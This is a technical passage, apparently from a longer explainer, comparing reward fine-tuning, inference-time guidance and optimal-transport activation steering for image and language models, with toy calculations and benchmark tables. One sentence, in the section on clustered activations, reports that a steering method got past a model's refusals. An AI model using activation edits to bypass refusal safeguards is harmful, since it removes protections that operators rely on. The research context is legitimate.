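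A calculation with two possible images, one with reward 1 and one with reward 0, shows how large the discrepancy can be. For a model that has already reached the reward tilt, the last column compares the correction from RAM's rule with the correction the tilt needs.

| Base probability of the rewarded image, given X_t | λ | Probability under the tilt | RAM's correction, as a share of the exact one |
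|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1 | 52.5% | 99.8% |
| 5% | 0.1 | 5.5% | 105% |
| 50% | 3 | 95% | 30% |
| 5% | 3 | 51% | 162% |

At λ = 3, the rule is too weak when the rewarded image is already common and too strong when it is rare. Training therefore does not converge to the tilted distribution.

The effective λ can also change during training. Bergmeister and colleagues normalize each image's reward by subtracting the average over 24 images from the same prompt, then dividing by the standard deviation across all prompts in the training step. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the tilt, but dividing by the standard deviation rescales λ. If the model's images become more alike in reward, the standard deviation falls and the same setting steers the model more strongly toward high reward.

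A RAM update on GenEval took 0.66 GPU-hours, compared with 0.70 for Flow-GRPO, so avoiding the SDE saved little compute per update. RAM's advantage comes more from how much the model learns from each update. Flow-GRPO trains on noisy states from a single path, which are strongly correlated, while RAM draws noise independently eight times for each image.

### Learning from preference pairs

Diffusion-DPO (2023) trains directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. The idea is to rearrange the formula for the reward tilt:

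λr(x) = log[q*(x)/ρ_1(x)] + log Z.

The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards, so log Z cancels. The probability that people prefer x to x′ is then 1/(1 + e^{−m}), where

m = (1/λ){log[q*(x)/ρ_1(x)] − log[q*(x′)/ρ_1(x′)]}.

A developer can therefore fit the steered distribution directly to the recorded choices. If people prefer x to x′ 73% of the time, then m = 1. With λ = 2, the steered model's odds of producing x rather than x′ should be e², or about 7.4, times the base model's. The implicit regulariser is endpoint KL, and the ideal target is the reward tilt.

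The log-densities in this formula are intractable for diffusion models, so Diffusion-DPO replaces each log-ratio with a measure of how much better the new network denoises that image than the base network does. Because this measure is a surrogate, the guarantee about the tilt is only approximate. The data also limit the method, because the loss compares only images in the dataset, many of which may come from other generators. If all annotators prefer x to x′, the best-fitting m is infinite for any λ, so the penalty no longer limits how far the model favours x.

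### Adjoint Matching on the ODE

*Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* keeps the backward sweep but replaces the noisy simulation with the ODE sampling that the base model normally uses. The path follows the fine-tuned velocity v_θ, the lean adjoint z_t is computed backward along it using the Jacobian of v_base, and v_θ − v_base is regressed on z_t. Only one ODE path passes through each point, so at the optimum z_t equals the value gradient on every path instead of only on average.

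The paper states that this method does not sample the exact reward tilt, which would require the memoryless schedule. But the method avoids that schedule's extreme early noise, and the paper reports that it converges much faster. With a quadratic penalty and a full sweep, the method addresses the control problem for drift-relative transport, so its target is the transport optimum.

The paper's higher-order penalties, ‖u‖^p/p, described earlier, also change the problem. If the base velocity were zero, moving a sample from x to y would incur a penalty of ‖y − x‖^p/p. Using p = 4 instead of p = 2 lowers the penalty for short moves and raises it for long ones. The only change to the loop is to rescale the length of z_t before the regression.

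The backward sweep is expensive for large models, so the paper truncates it to the last few steps. These are the times per update for the 4-billion-parameter version of FLUX.2-Klein, sampled in 20 steps:

| Steps in the backward sweep | Seconds per update |
|---|---|
| 20 (all) | 345.5 |
| 3 | 65.3 |
| 1 | 32.2 |

Each extra step adds about 16.5 seconds, so the sweep accounts for nearly all the cost of the full method.

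The paper justifies truncation theoretically by arguing that the optimal control can be strongest late in the run, which it proves for one-dimensional Gaussians when the noise is wider than the data. For standard Gaussian noise and data with standard deviation s, the control peaks at t = 1/(1 + s²), which is 0.99 for s = 0.1 but only 0.5 for s = 1. The argument therefore supports truncation in directions where the data is narrow, which are the ones that lead off the data manifold.

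For the thin Gaussian from the discussion of manifolds, with s = 0.01, the last twentieth of the run supplies 88% of the optimal shift across the manifold but only 3% of the shift along it. If the control acts only in that period, and λ is large enough to shift samples by 2 along the manifold, they also move about 53 thicknesses off it, compared with 2 under the full control. This is a harsh test because the linear reward pulls equally in both directions. A reward whose gradient points mostly along the manifold would push samples off it less.

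Training on only the last steps also changes the velocities at earlier steps, because the same weights compute the velocity at every time. The truncated loss doesn't penalise those earlier changes. The paper leaves a principled choice of truncation to future work.

### Learning the value gradient with a second network

VGG-Flow, the method in *Value Gradient Guidance for Flow Matching Alignment* (2025), also starts from deterministic control. It learns the value gradient and trains the difference between the fine-tuned and base velocities to match it. The training signal comes from a consistency equation derived from the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation.

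Differentiating the noise-free Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation with respect to x shows what the value gradient g_t = ∇V_t must satisfy:

∂_tg_t + (∇g_t)(v_t + g_t) + (∇v_t)ᵀg_t = 0, with g_1 = λ∇r.

The first two terms are the rate of change of g_t along a steered path, so this is the lean adjoint equation in another form. A network can learn to satisfy this form at individual points, without solving backward from the end of the path. But any error in the learned gradient passes directly into the fine-tuned velocity.

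Lee and colleagues find that, without components they consider redundant, VGG-Flow is a first-order estimate that multiplies the reward gradient at the denoiser's guess by the transposed Jacobian of the denoiser. This estimate has the blur problem early in the run, but the method's weighting makes the guidance proportional to t², so the guidance is weakest when the bias is largest.

### Wasserstein-Tilted Flow Maps

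A flow map can jump from a noisy state to a finished sample in one network evaluation, so it avoids most of the cost of simulation. The method of Mammadov and colleagues fine-tunes such a map directly for the drift-relative transport problem. Their network w_{s,t} represents the average velocity over a jump from time s to time t:

X_{s,t}(x) = x + (t − s)w_{s,t}(x).

When s and t coincide, w_{t,t} is the ordinary velocity of the ODE.

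Mammadov and colleagues had no success with the obvious approach of generating a sample with one jump, computing its reward minus the control cost, and backpropagating. The reward depends on the long jump w_{0,1}, but the control cost depends only on the velocity w_{t,t}. The network could therefore raise the reward by changing its long jumps while leaving the velocity almost unchanged, which kept the measured cost low. Adding a loss meant to keep the jumps consistent with the velocity did not prevent this.

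Their solution is to train the velocity on the value gradient. Each update uses a frozen copy of the current network, with velocity w̄_{t,t} and control ū_t = w̄_{t,t} − v_t, and proceeds as follows:

1. Draw noise and two times t < τ, with τ uniform between t and 1. Jump from 0 to t, from t to τ, and from τ to 1.
2. Estimate the value at x_t as V̂ = λr(x_1) − ½(1 − t)‖ū_τ(x_τ)‖².
3. Differentiate V̂ with respect to x_t, and regress w_{t,t} on the base velocity plus this gradient.
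4. Train the longer jumps to agree with the new velocity, a process called *self-distillation*.

The estimate in step 2 replaces the integral of the control cost over time with the cost at one random time. In the toy case at the optimum, the true cost from t = 0 is about 0.79λ², and single estimates range from 0.5λ² to λ². The estimate and its gradient are both unbiased if the flow map is exact.

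Mammadov and colleagues prove that replacing a control with its value gradient never lowers the objective from any starting point, and that the process stops improving only at the optimum. For example, with a zero base velocity, the reward −½x², λ = 1 and a starting point of 1, the objective is −0.5 without control, −0.284 after one exact update and −0.25 at the optimum. The overall guarantee assumes a perfect fit and unlimited samples.

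Self-distillation is necessary because the next update relies on the jumps to generate samples and estimate values. It also lets the finished model still generate an image in a few steps. But the method starts from a flow map, so anyone with only an ordinary flow model has to distil one first. Mammadov and colleagues don't count this extra training in their comparisons. The proof also doesn't cover their main image experiments, which use the Euclidean gradient.

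### The methods compared

| Method | Needs a reward gradient? | Samples for training | Target distribution | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjoint Matching | Yes | Stochastic, memoryless | Reward tilt | Discretising the heavy early noise |
| RAM | No | Deterministic, then fresh noise | Close to the reward tilt for small λ | Dropped control-cost gradient |
| DDPO | No | Stochastic | Highest reward, with no penalty for leaving the base | Noisy estimates and over-optimisation |
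| DPOK, Flow-GRPO | No | Stochastic | Path-KL optimum, which is the tilt only if memoryless | Noisy estimates |
| Diffusion-DPO | No, uses comparisons | None, fixed dataset | Reward tilt implied by the comparisons | Surrogate for the log-densities |
| Deterministic adjoint matching | Yes | Deterministic | Drift-relative transport optimum, with p = 2 and a full sweep | Truncation |
| VGG-Flow | Yes | Deterministic | Drift-relative transport optimum | Learned value gradient |
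| Wasserstein-Tilted Flow Maps | Yes | Deterministic jumps | Drift-relative transport optimum, with the exact gradient | Flow-map errors and the dropped Jacobian |

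## How can the control be approximated while sampling?

A developer can leave the model's weights unchanged and compute the control during sampling. This avoids a new training run for every reward but makes each image slower to generate. The exact control depends on everything the base model might still produce from the current noisy sample, so practical methods approximate it. They differ mainly in where they evaluate the reward.

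For the reward tilt, the steered ODE derived earlier adds (1 − t)/t times the following guidance term to the base velocity:

∇V_t(x) = ∇log E[exp(λr(X_1)) | X_t = x].

Estimating this expectation directly would take many complete runs from the same x, at every step of every image.

### The clean-sample shortcut

The usual shortcut replaces the random finished sample X_1 with its average, the denoiser's prediction D_t(x) = E[X_1 | X_t = x]. The guidance term becomes

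λ∇_x r(D_t(x)).

The prediction takes almost no extra compute because D_t(x) = x + (1 − t)v_t(x), and the sampler already computes v_t. The gradient takes one backward pass through the network per step. *Diffusion posterior sampling* (DPS) is the best-known method of this kind.

The shortcut works late in the run, when little about the image is undecided. Earlier, the average of the possible images may be unlike any of them. Suppose the base model outputs −1 or 1 with equal probability, λ = 1, and

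r(x) = 1.5x³ − x.

The reward is −0.5 at −1 and 0.5 at 1, so the reward tilt gives the output 1 a 73% share. Between the two outputs, the reward has a misleading peak of 0.31 at −0.47. The base model never produces −0.47, but the denoiser often predicts values near it. A learned reward can have similar errors on blurred averages because it was trained on finished images.

At t = ½, the point x = 0 is halfway between the modes, and the denoiser predicts 0. The exact guidance term is 0.92, which pushes toward the better output. The shortcut gives −2, which is more than twice as large in magnitude and pushes toward the worse output. The next table shows how often the base model's noisy samples fall where the shortcut has the wrong sign.

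| Time t | Share of noisy samples pushed the wrong way |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | over 99.9% |
| 0.25 | 85% |
| 0.5 | 25% |
| 0.75 | 0.2% |

When the steered ODE is solved numerically with the shortcut, only about 20% of samples end at 1, the better of the two possible outputs, compared with 50% without steering. This happens even though the reward ranks the two outputs correctly.

### Too much pull within a single mode

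*Are we really tilting?* identifies another error, which appears even when the data have only one mode. It studies guidance that replaces the expectation with an average over k random finished samples. For Gaussian data and a quadratic reward, one random sample gives the same gradient on average as the clean-sample shortcut, so the result applies to both.

In the toy case, the base is N(0,1), the reward is r(x) = −(x − a)², and λ = 1. The reward tilt moves the mean 67% of the way to the target a and reduces the variance to 0.33. The shortcut overshoots the target, moving the mean 108% of the way, and reduces the variance to 0.14.

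The shortcut pulls too hard because it ignores the spread of possible endpoints. Averaging exp(λr) over a wide range of endpoints flattens it, so the exact pull is weak while the image is still undecided. The paper's remedy, called reward damping, replaces λ with

λ_t = λ / (1 + 2λs_t²),

where s_t² is the variance of X_1 given X_t. In the toy case λ_t rises from ⅓ at the start to ½ halfway through and 1 at the end. Damping needs no extra network evaluations, and it recovers the reward tilt exactly when the data are Gaussian with equal variance in every direction. For images, the developer has to tune the assumed variance of the data. When the authors rewarded blueness on FLUX.1, undamped guidance lost the artist and the candles that the prompt asked for, while damped guidance kept them. That evidence consists of a few example images.

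The output improves only slowly as more random endpoints are used. The output with k endpoints provably differs from the output with one by at most a constant times √log k. Going from 8 endpoints to 64 therefore takes eight times the computation but raises this limit by only 41%. *Diamond Maps* reduces the computation per endpoint by training a flow map that draws a random finished sample in one step, but the improvement with k is still slow.

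### Weighting and resampling particles

Gradients don't help when the reward is flat around each mode. *Are we really tilting?* gives the example of two equal, symmetric modes, with reward −R on the left and 0 on the right. The reward's gradient is zero almost everywhere, so guidance leaves half the samples on each side for any finite k.

Best-of-n sampling avoids this problem because it uses reward values instead of gradients. It generates n samples and keeps the one with the highest reward. If the samples are unsteered, the one it keeps is on the right with probability 1 − 2^(−n), or 94% for n = 4. The reward tilt would put 73% of the probability there if λR = 1. Best-of-n has no λ, so n alone sets the strength of steering. It multiplies the density of any output by at most n, so its KL divergence from the base model stays below log n.

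Feynman-Kac steering spreads the selection over the whole run. Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, generate k samples at once, called particles, and repeat three steps:

1. Propose: advance each particle with the base model's stochastic sampler.
2. Weight: give each particle a weight that depends on its estimated final reward. One choice is exp(λ × change in the estimate since the last weighting).
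3. Resample: draw k particles with replacement, with probabilities proportional to the weights.

Resampling tends to make several copies of promising particles and remove poor ones. Fresh noise in the next step separates the copies, which would stay identical under a deterministic sampler. A developer can also use gradient guidance to propose moves, if the weights correct for the difference between the guided and base samplers.

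The estimated reward is usually the reward at the clean-sample prediction. As the number of particles k goes to infinity, their distribution converges to the reward tilt even if this estimate is badly wrong, because the weights along each path multiply to exp(λr(x_1)), up to a constant. The changes in the estimate add up to the final reward minus the first estimate, and the first estimate is the same for every particle because pure noise contains no information about the image. Resampling also changes which initial noise draws survive, so the limit has no initial-value bias. The closeness measure is therefore endpoint KL.

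Wrong estimates do matter when there are few particles. In the two-output example, early weights favour particles whose prediction is near the false peak at −0.47. Particles that finish at −1 lose weight at the end, but by then every particle heading for 1 may have disappeared.

Weights can also degenerate, with a few particles holding nearly all the total weight. In the toy case with r(x) = x, if only the finished samples are weighted, the effective number of particles is about k·exp(−λ²). For λ = 2, a thousand particles give an effective number of about 18. If the reward is the sum of d such independent coordinates, the exponent becomes −dλ², so the number of particles needed grows exponentially with d.

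Resampling during the run divides the problem into smaller ones. With five equally informative stages and exact estimates, about 45% of the particles remain effective at each stage for λ = 2. But after repeated copying, many of the surviving particles descend from the same earlier one, which reduces variety. Better weights can't remove the difficulty for every reward, because exact tilting is computationally hard for some.

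Singhal and colleagues used only four particles, with λ = 10, 100 sampling steps and five resampling times. The reward was ImageReward, and each particle's weight depended on its highest estimate so far. At this λ, an estimate 0.5 higher multiplies a particle's weight by 148, so resampling comes close to copying a single particle, and the many-particle guarantee is of little help.

They obtained these results with Stable Diffusion 1.5. For the methods with four particles, the scores belong to the particle with the highest reward.

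| Method | Seconds per run | GenEval | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.4 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Gradient guidance | 20 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Best of 4 | – | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Feynman-Kac steering, 4 particles | 8.1 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Feynman-Kac steering with gradient guidance | 55 | 0.56 | 1.29 |

Gradient guidance raised the reward it was optimising but hardly changed the independent GenEval score. Feynman-Kac steering improved GenEval, but about three quarters of that gain comes from having four images to choose from, since best-of-4 achieves that much without steering. Steering four particles through 100 steps takes 400 network evaluations, four times as many as one ordinary sample, and needs no backward passes.

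### Optimising the control at each step

Diffusion Trajectory Matching (Pandey et al.) starts from the path-KL objective. Choosing all the controls together would require differentiating through the whole sampling run, so the method chooses each control as if the remaining steps were unguided and relies on later controls to correct earlier mistakes.

At each step, the control u_t shifts the network's input from x_t to x_t + γu_t, where γ is a guidance weight. The sampler then takes N gradient steps on u_t to reduce two terms, the loss at the clean-sample prediction and the squared difference between the guided and unguided means of the next state. The practical loss replaces the second term with an upper bound whose weights differ from those in the path KL, so it enforces path KL only loosely.

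The method still relies on the clean-sample prediction, so it can also move toward the false peak. In the two-output example, small gradient steps from x = 0 lead toward the prediction −0.47. The penalty limits how far the control moves in that direction but doesn't reverse the direction.

Each sampling step takes N + 2 forward passes and N backward passes. With 50 steps and N = 5, for example, one image takes 350 forward and 250 backward passes. This computation produced the large improvement in deblurring described earlier. The deblurring loss compares the output with a damaged photograph, which narrows down the possible images far more than a general preference does.

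### Looking ahead with a flow map

Flow Map Reward Guidance, from Huang and colleagues, uses a flow map to evaluate the reward at the endpoint the base ODE would reach from x_t, instead of at the denoiser's prediction, which is an average of endpoints. In a comparison at early noise levels posted by IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, the denoiser's predictions are blurry and nearly useless, one flow-map step gives better predictions, and four steps give very clear images.

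Approximating the flow map with one large Euler step of the ODE gives the endpoint x + (1 − t)v_t(x), the clean-sample prediction. Huang and colleagues therefore interpret DPS as a coarse version of their deterministic control rather than an approximation to the reward tilt.

In the two-output example, the flow map's endpoint is always −1 or 1, so the false peak has no effect. But small changes to x_t don't move the endpoint, so the Jacobian and the guidance are both zero, and half the samples still end at −1. Trying several noise draws can help, and Huang and colleagues find that at most four restarts are enough, even for complex learned rewards.

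The method measures closeness by the energy of the control, which corresponds to the drift-relative transport cost. The guidance is nearly optimal for small λ. For larger λ, Huang and colleagues prove that it is the best push if steering acts for only an instant. But the sampler applies such a push at every step without accounting for later pushes, so the total push is too large.

For the base N(0,1) with r(x) = −(x − a)² and λ = 1, the optimal control moves the mean 76% of the way to a and leaves a variance of 0.058. Applying guidance until the end moves the mean 96% of the way and leaves a variance of 0.002. Stopping the guidance at t ≈ 0.46 and letting the base flow finish gives exactly the optimal output. Huang and colleagues prove that, for Gaussian data and this kind of reward, some stopping time always recovers the optimal variance. This time depends on λ and the width of the data,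 so developers have to tune it for images.

A guidance step normally takes two flow-map evaluations, one to advance the sample and one to find its endpoint. The version without the Jacobian needs less compute. When the compute budget is very small, it finds only the endpoint and moves the sample in a straight line toward it. Huang and colleagues compared several methods on the same FLUX.1-dev flow map.

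| Method | Network evaluations | GenEval accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ReNO, which optimises only the initial noise | 58 | 0.716 |
| Best-of-N | 128 | 0.758 |
| FMTT, which steers many particles toward the reward tilt | 1,400 | 0.771 |
| Flow Map Reward Guidance, with the Jacobian | 20 | 0.770 |

The last method matches FMTT's GenEval accuracy with 70 times fewer evaluations. The saving in time may be smaller, because each gradient also needs a backward pass through the flow map. The table doesn't include the compute used to train the flow map. GenEval doesn't measure closeness to the base model, so the two methods may still differ in how close they stay to it.

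### Steering a whole population

Some preferences concern a set of images. A developer may want a face generator to produce young, middle-aged and old people equally often, and no fixed score for a single face can express that. Luan, Ng and Ling (2026), in *Inference-Time Attribute Distribution Alignment for Unconditional Diffusion*, steer a batch of M samples together. A classifier assigns each finished image a probability for every category, and the average over the batch is the estimated attribute distribution p̂. The method minimises

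KL(p̂‖target) + (ρ/2) Σ_i ∫‖u_t^i‖² dt,

where u_t^i is the control on sample i, the integral runs over the sampling time, and ρ sets the price of control.

The KL term compares the batch only with the developer's target. The control energy alone keeps samples close to what the base model would have produced, so closeness is again measured by a transport cost. A reward tilt would change how often each kind of face appears without altering individual faces, whereas this method changes wrinkles and face shapes in the paper's example images.

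The gradient of the KL term gives each category j a reward of log(target_j/p̂_j). If 80% of a batch is middle-aged and the target is one third, the middle-aged category gets a reward of −0.88. A category with the same target but 10% of the batch gets 1.20. These rewards go to zero as the batch approaches the target, whereas a fixed reward for one age group would stay the same.

Each round of the algorithm runs the whole batch to the end, carries the gradient back through the sampler, and updates every control. The classifier therefore evaluates finished samples rather than clean-sample predictions. A round with K sampling steps takes K forward and K backward passes per image, and Luan and colleagues estimate that a backward pass takes two to three times as much compute as a forward pass. Ten rounds of 20 steps would take as much compute per image as 600 to 800 forward passes, compared with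 20 for ordinary sampling.

In one test, the target was an equal share of samples in each of four racial categories, as labelled by a classifier. Total variation is the share of samples whose labels would have to change to match the target.

| Method | Total variation from target | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.56 | 50.7 |
| Particle guidance, using clean-sample predictions | 0.37 | 104.4 |
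| Luan and colleagues | 0.028 | 45.6 |

Particle guidance applied the same mismatch cost to clean-sample predictions, and its image quality was much worse. This suggests that simulating the full run is worthwhile here, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

Luan and colleagues report an improved FID on CIFAR-100, but they compared the outputs with training images resampled to the target proportions, so matching those proportions lowers FID even if individual images look no better. At least one of their fairness measures also uses the classifier that guided the samples, so it can't detect images that merely fool that classifier. Small batches are another limitation because they make p̂ a noisy estimate.

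### Learning to score noisy images

A network that estimates V_t(x) directly from a noisy sample would replace the shortcut. Singhal and colleagues describe a way to train one by adding noise to images, fitting the network by least squares to the exponentiated rewards of the clean originals, and taking the logarithm of its output. If the exponent includes λ and the base model reproduces the training data, a perfect fit gives log E[exp(λr(X_1)) | X_t = x].

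Fitting the reward itself, the more stable option mentioned earlier, gives λE[r(X_1) | X_t = x] after scaling. In the two-output example at t = ½ and x = 0, the gradient of this expression is 1.00 for λ = 1, close to the exact value of 0.92. For λ = 5, it is 5.00, while the exact value is 1.97. The gradient points toward the better output in both cases, but it is much too large when λ is large.

For images, it is difficult to train such a network without losing the broad knowledge of an existing reward model. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (Go, Chung and colleagues, 2026) connects a pretrained diffusion model to a pretrained reward model at a point where their internal representations are compatible. The diffusion model can already process noisy latents, the compressed representations in which many image generators work. The combined network scores a noisy latent directly,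 so the sampler no longer has to predict a clean image before computing its reward.

Go and colleagues report that this makes DPS 3.2 times faster. The same scores speed up fine-tuning, because training no longer has to run every sample to the end. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* reports speed-ups of 2.3 times for DiffusionNFT, a fine-tuning method, and 1.3 times for direct reward fine-tuning.

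During guidance, each step needs one evaluation of the value network and one backward pass through it, on top of the base model's usual evaluation. With an exact V_t, the memoryless steered ODE gives the reward tilt, so the measure of closeness is endpoint KL. The value network doesn't impose a measure of closeness by itself, and following an approximate value with a hand-tuned strength doesn't guarantee the reward tilt. Large pushes can also move the sample to noisy states unlike those the value network was trained on.

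## Can a model's activations be transported instead?

Activations are the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. A developer can transport these instead of the samples, and the map that moves them least has a simple formula when they are roughly Gaussian. But moving activations as little as possible doesn't guarantee that the model's outputs change as little as possible.

Activation steering edits the activations at one or more layers and lets the rest of the network run as usual. It needs no reward function. The developer runs the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, such as plain captions and the same captions with "watercolour" added, and records the activations at some layer. Activations from the plain captions form the source distribution, and those from the watercolour captions form the target. Finding the map from source to target that moves activations the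 least on average is Monge's problem again.

### The cheapest map between two Gaussians

Suppose the source is Gaussian with mean m_1 and covariance Σ_1, and the target is Gaussian with mean m_2 and covariance Σ_2. An affine map

T(x) = m_2 + A(x − m_1)

sends one mean to the other and turns the covariance into AΣ_1Aᵀ, so it reaches the target if AΣ_1Aᵀ = Σ_2. Many matrices satisfy this equation. By Brenier's theorem, the optimal one is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues. For a symmetric A, multiplying both sides of the equation by Σ_1^{1/2} on the left and right gives

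(Σ_1^{1/2}AΣ_1^{1/2})² = Σ_1^{1/2}Σ_2Σ_1^{1/2}.

Taking the square root and solving for A gives

A = Σ_1^{−1/2}(Σ_1^{1/2}Σ_2Σ_1^{1/2})^{1/2}Σ_1^{−1/2}.

If the two covariances are equal, A is the identity matrix and T(x) = x + (m_2 − m_1). Adding the difference of the means, a common form of activation steering, is therefore optimal transport between Gaussians with equal covariances.

*Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) derives both maps without assuming Gaussian activations. The mean shift has the least mean squared displacement of any affine map that matches the means, and the map with the matrix A above has the least of any that also matches the covariances. The paper uses these maps to make a language model's text less toxic. *SAKE* (2025) later used the full affine map to edit facts in language models.

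### Why a constant shift can overshoot

Suppose one neuron's activation has mean 0 and standard deviation 2 on source prompts, and mean 3 and standard deviation 1 on target prompts. The optimal map is T(a) = 3 + a/2, while the mean shift adds 3 to every activation.

| Activation before steering | After the mean shift | After optimal transport |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | −1 | 1 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 5 |

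The shift overshoots for activations that start high and falls short for those that start low. About 32% of shifted activations end up more than 2 away from the target mean, compared with 5% of activations on real target prompts. Later layers then receive values that are unusual for either kind of prompt.

Even so, the shift moves activations less, with a mean squared displacement of 9 compared with 10 for optimal transport. Optimal transport has the least displacement only among maps that reach the target distribution, and the shift doesn't reach it.

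### One map per neuron

Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, brought this approach to image generators. Their method, Activation Transport (AcT), avoids the full covariance matrix, which a few hundred prompts can't determine for a layer with thousands of neurons. It fits a separate map for each neuron instead:

1. Run both sets of prompts and average each neuron's activation over all words or image positions.
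2. Sort the source averages and the target averages, and pair them by rank. In one dimension this pairing is optimal.
3. Fit a straight line, ωa + β, to the pairs by least squares.
4. Run the prompts again with this layer's maps switched on, and fit the next layer.

The last step accounts for how editing one layer changes the next layer's input. The slope ω equals the ratio of the two standard deviations times the correlation between the sorted lists. For large Gaussian samples, that correlation approaches 1, which gives the optimal map from the example above.

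Mapping each neuron separately ignores correlations between neurons. Suppose two neurons are uncorrelated on source prompts but have a correlation of 0.8 on target prompts, with the same means and variances. The maps then leave both neurons unchanged, although for standard normal neurons the squared W2 between the two joint distributions is 0.42. The maps are also fitted to averages over image positions but applied at each position, where activations vary more.

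A dial α between 0 and 1 sets the strength:

T_α(a) = (1 − α)a + αT(a).

In the one-neuron example, α = ½ gives a mean and a standard deviation of 1.5, both halfway to the target. Raising α above 1 makes little sense, since at α = 2 every activation becomes 6, whatever it was before. When Rodríguez and colleagues steered a language model toward topics such as football, AcT worked best near α = 1, while a mean shift had to be about 2.5 times its natural size.

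### Styles and pink elephants

They tested AcT on two image generators, a distilled version of SDXL and FLUX.1-schnell. For each of six styles, the source prompts were 2,048 photo captions and the target prompts were the same captions with style words added. They then generated images from 512 new captions. With AcT at full strength, a CLIP classifier assigned about 95% of the SDXL images to the intended style, up from about 12%. The images kept about 80% of their similarity to the original captions.

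ITI-C, a rival method that adds a constant vector found by a linear classifier, could also control style, but its best strength was 2 on SDXL and 1 on FLUX, so a developer has to tune the strength for each model.

The other test was negation. Image generators often draw a pink elephant when the prompt asks for a picture without one. Rodríguez and colleagues fitted maps from prompts that include the elephant to prompts that don't. AcT removed unwanted objects while keeping more of the picture than ITI-C did.

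A steered image can match its caption and still look nothing like what the base model would have drawn, so caption similarity doesn't measure closeness to the base model. Both generators need only four denoising steps, so these results also provide little evidence about how an edit compounds over a long sampling run.

### Activations that form clusters

Rodríguez and colleagues justify straight-line maps by noting that activations mostly have a single peak. In *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026) find clusters in language models' activations. Both can be true because a distribution with several clusters can have a single peak along each coordinate.

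Suppose the source has equal clusters at 0 and 10, and the target has equal clusters at 1 and 9. Both means are 5, so a mean shift does nothing, although both clusters need to move. Abdullaev and colleagues group each set of activations into clusters and compute a coupling between the cluster centres that keeps transport distances small. They then move each activation by a blend of the cluster shifts, giving more weight to nearby clusters. In their tests, this got past a model's refusals and reduced toxicity better than a single shift did.

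*One Vector or Many?* (2026) examines how much the extra clusters add, and compares the methods at equal toxicity as well as at equal strength. The equal-toxicity comparison avoids the problem that made the earlier equal-λ comparison of transport and tilting misleading.

Some methods drop the Gaussian model. *DiMaS* (Khayatan, Meziane et al., 2026) computes a coupling between individual activations in models that control robots. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) fits a Schrödinger bridge between undesired and desired activations.

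### Masked diffusion language models

A masked diffusion language model starts with every word of a text hidden and fills in the words over several steps, not necessarily from left to right. It has no Gaussian noise or velocity field, so the formulas for controlling an image sampler don't apply directly, but it does have activations, like any other neural network.

*An Optimal Transport View of Activation Steering In Masked Diffusion Models*, which appeared at ICLR in 2026, fits an affine map h → Ah + b between the averaged activations of two contrasting prompt sets. Three common steering rules are special cases:

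| Rule | A | b |
|---|---|---|
| Activation addition | Identity | A chosen steering vector |
| Mean shift | Identity | m_2 − m_1 |
| Directional ablation, which deletes the component along a unit vector d | I − ddᵀ | 0 |

This unification is not very informative because all three matrices are symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, which makes each rule an optimal transport map from the source to whatever distribution it produces. The important difference is whether that distribution is the target, so the paper chooses a map that matches both the means and the covariances.

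The affine map improved instruction-following accuracy by 6.5 to 11.9 percentage points on LLaDA-Instruct, LLaDA 1.5 and Dream-Instruct, with no extra overhead during generation. These gains show that the steering works, but accuracy doesn't measure how much the rest of the model's behaviour has changed.

### Does least displacement mean least distortion?

The derivation of the affine map doesn't use the model's outputs, so it doesn't account for how much each activation affects them. For example, if the later layers compute a_1 + 100a_2 from two activations, moving a_1 by 1 changes the output by 1, while moving a_2 by only 0.1 changes it by 10.

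Displacement also depends on arbitrary units. In many networks, an engineer can multiply one neuron's output by 10 and divide the weights applied to it by 10 without changing the network's output. That neuron's squared displacement is then 100 times larger. Per-neuron maps rescale with the units and still make the same edit, but the full affine map can make a different one, so the "least" change can differ between two models that behave identically.

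Bounding W2 between outputs would require a Lipschitz constant for all the computation after the edit. If each of ten later layers can double a difference, a displacement of 0.01 can grow to about 10. It can grow further over the sampling run, because each denoising step feeds its result into the next. A Lipschitz constant would not be enough to bound KL, which becomes infinite if the edit moves any probability even slightly outside the base model's support.

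Small changes also accumulate in text. If an edit adds a KL of 0.01 at each word, a 200-word text generated one word at a time has a total KL of 2, the same as shifting the toy distribution by two standard deviations. In a masked diffusion model, a word fixed early also influences every word filled in later. There can also be many edits. *Token Commitment as a Control Surface for Steering Masked Diffusion Generation* (2026) applies its maps at all 16 layers from 9 to 24.

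For an image model with a stochastic sampler, a developer can measure the distortion more directly. An activation edit changes the network's velocity, so it acts as a control. The developer can compute the edit's path KL by comparing the velocities with and without it, regardless of how far it moves the activations.

Evidence from language models also gives reason to doubt the claim that matching activation distributions protects the output. Rodríguez and colleagues used AcT to reduce toxicity and measured side effects with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower means the model predicts the text better).

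| Model | Steering | Toxic continuations | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | None | 4.17% | 13.98 | 53.1% |
| Gemma2-2B | Mean shift | 0.54% | 14.21 | 51.6% |
| Gemma2-2B | AcT | 0.56% | 14.79 | 51.3% |
| Llama3-8B | None | 5.80% | 9.06 | 65.3% |
| Llama3-8B | Mean shift | 1.38% | 9.56 | 64.7% |
| Llama3-8B | AcT | 1.35% | 9.56 | 64.5% |

The mean shift reduced toxicity as effectively as AcT. It raised perplexity by 0.23 on Gemma2-2B, compared with 0.81 for AcT, and the two increases were equal on Llama3-8B. Matching the spread of each neuron's activations as well as their mean gave no visible protection against higher perplexity in this test.

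### Limiting the damage

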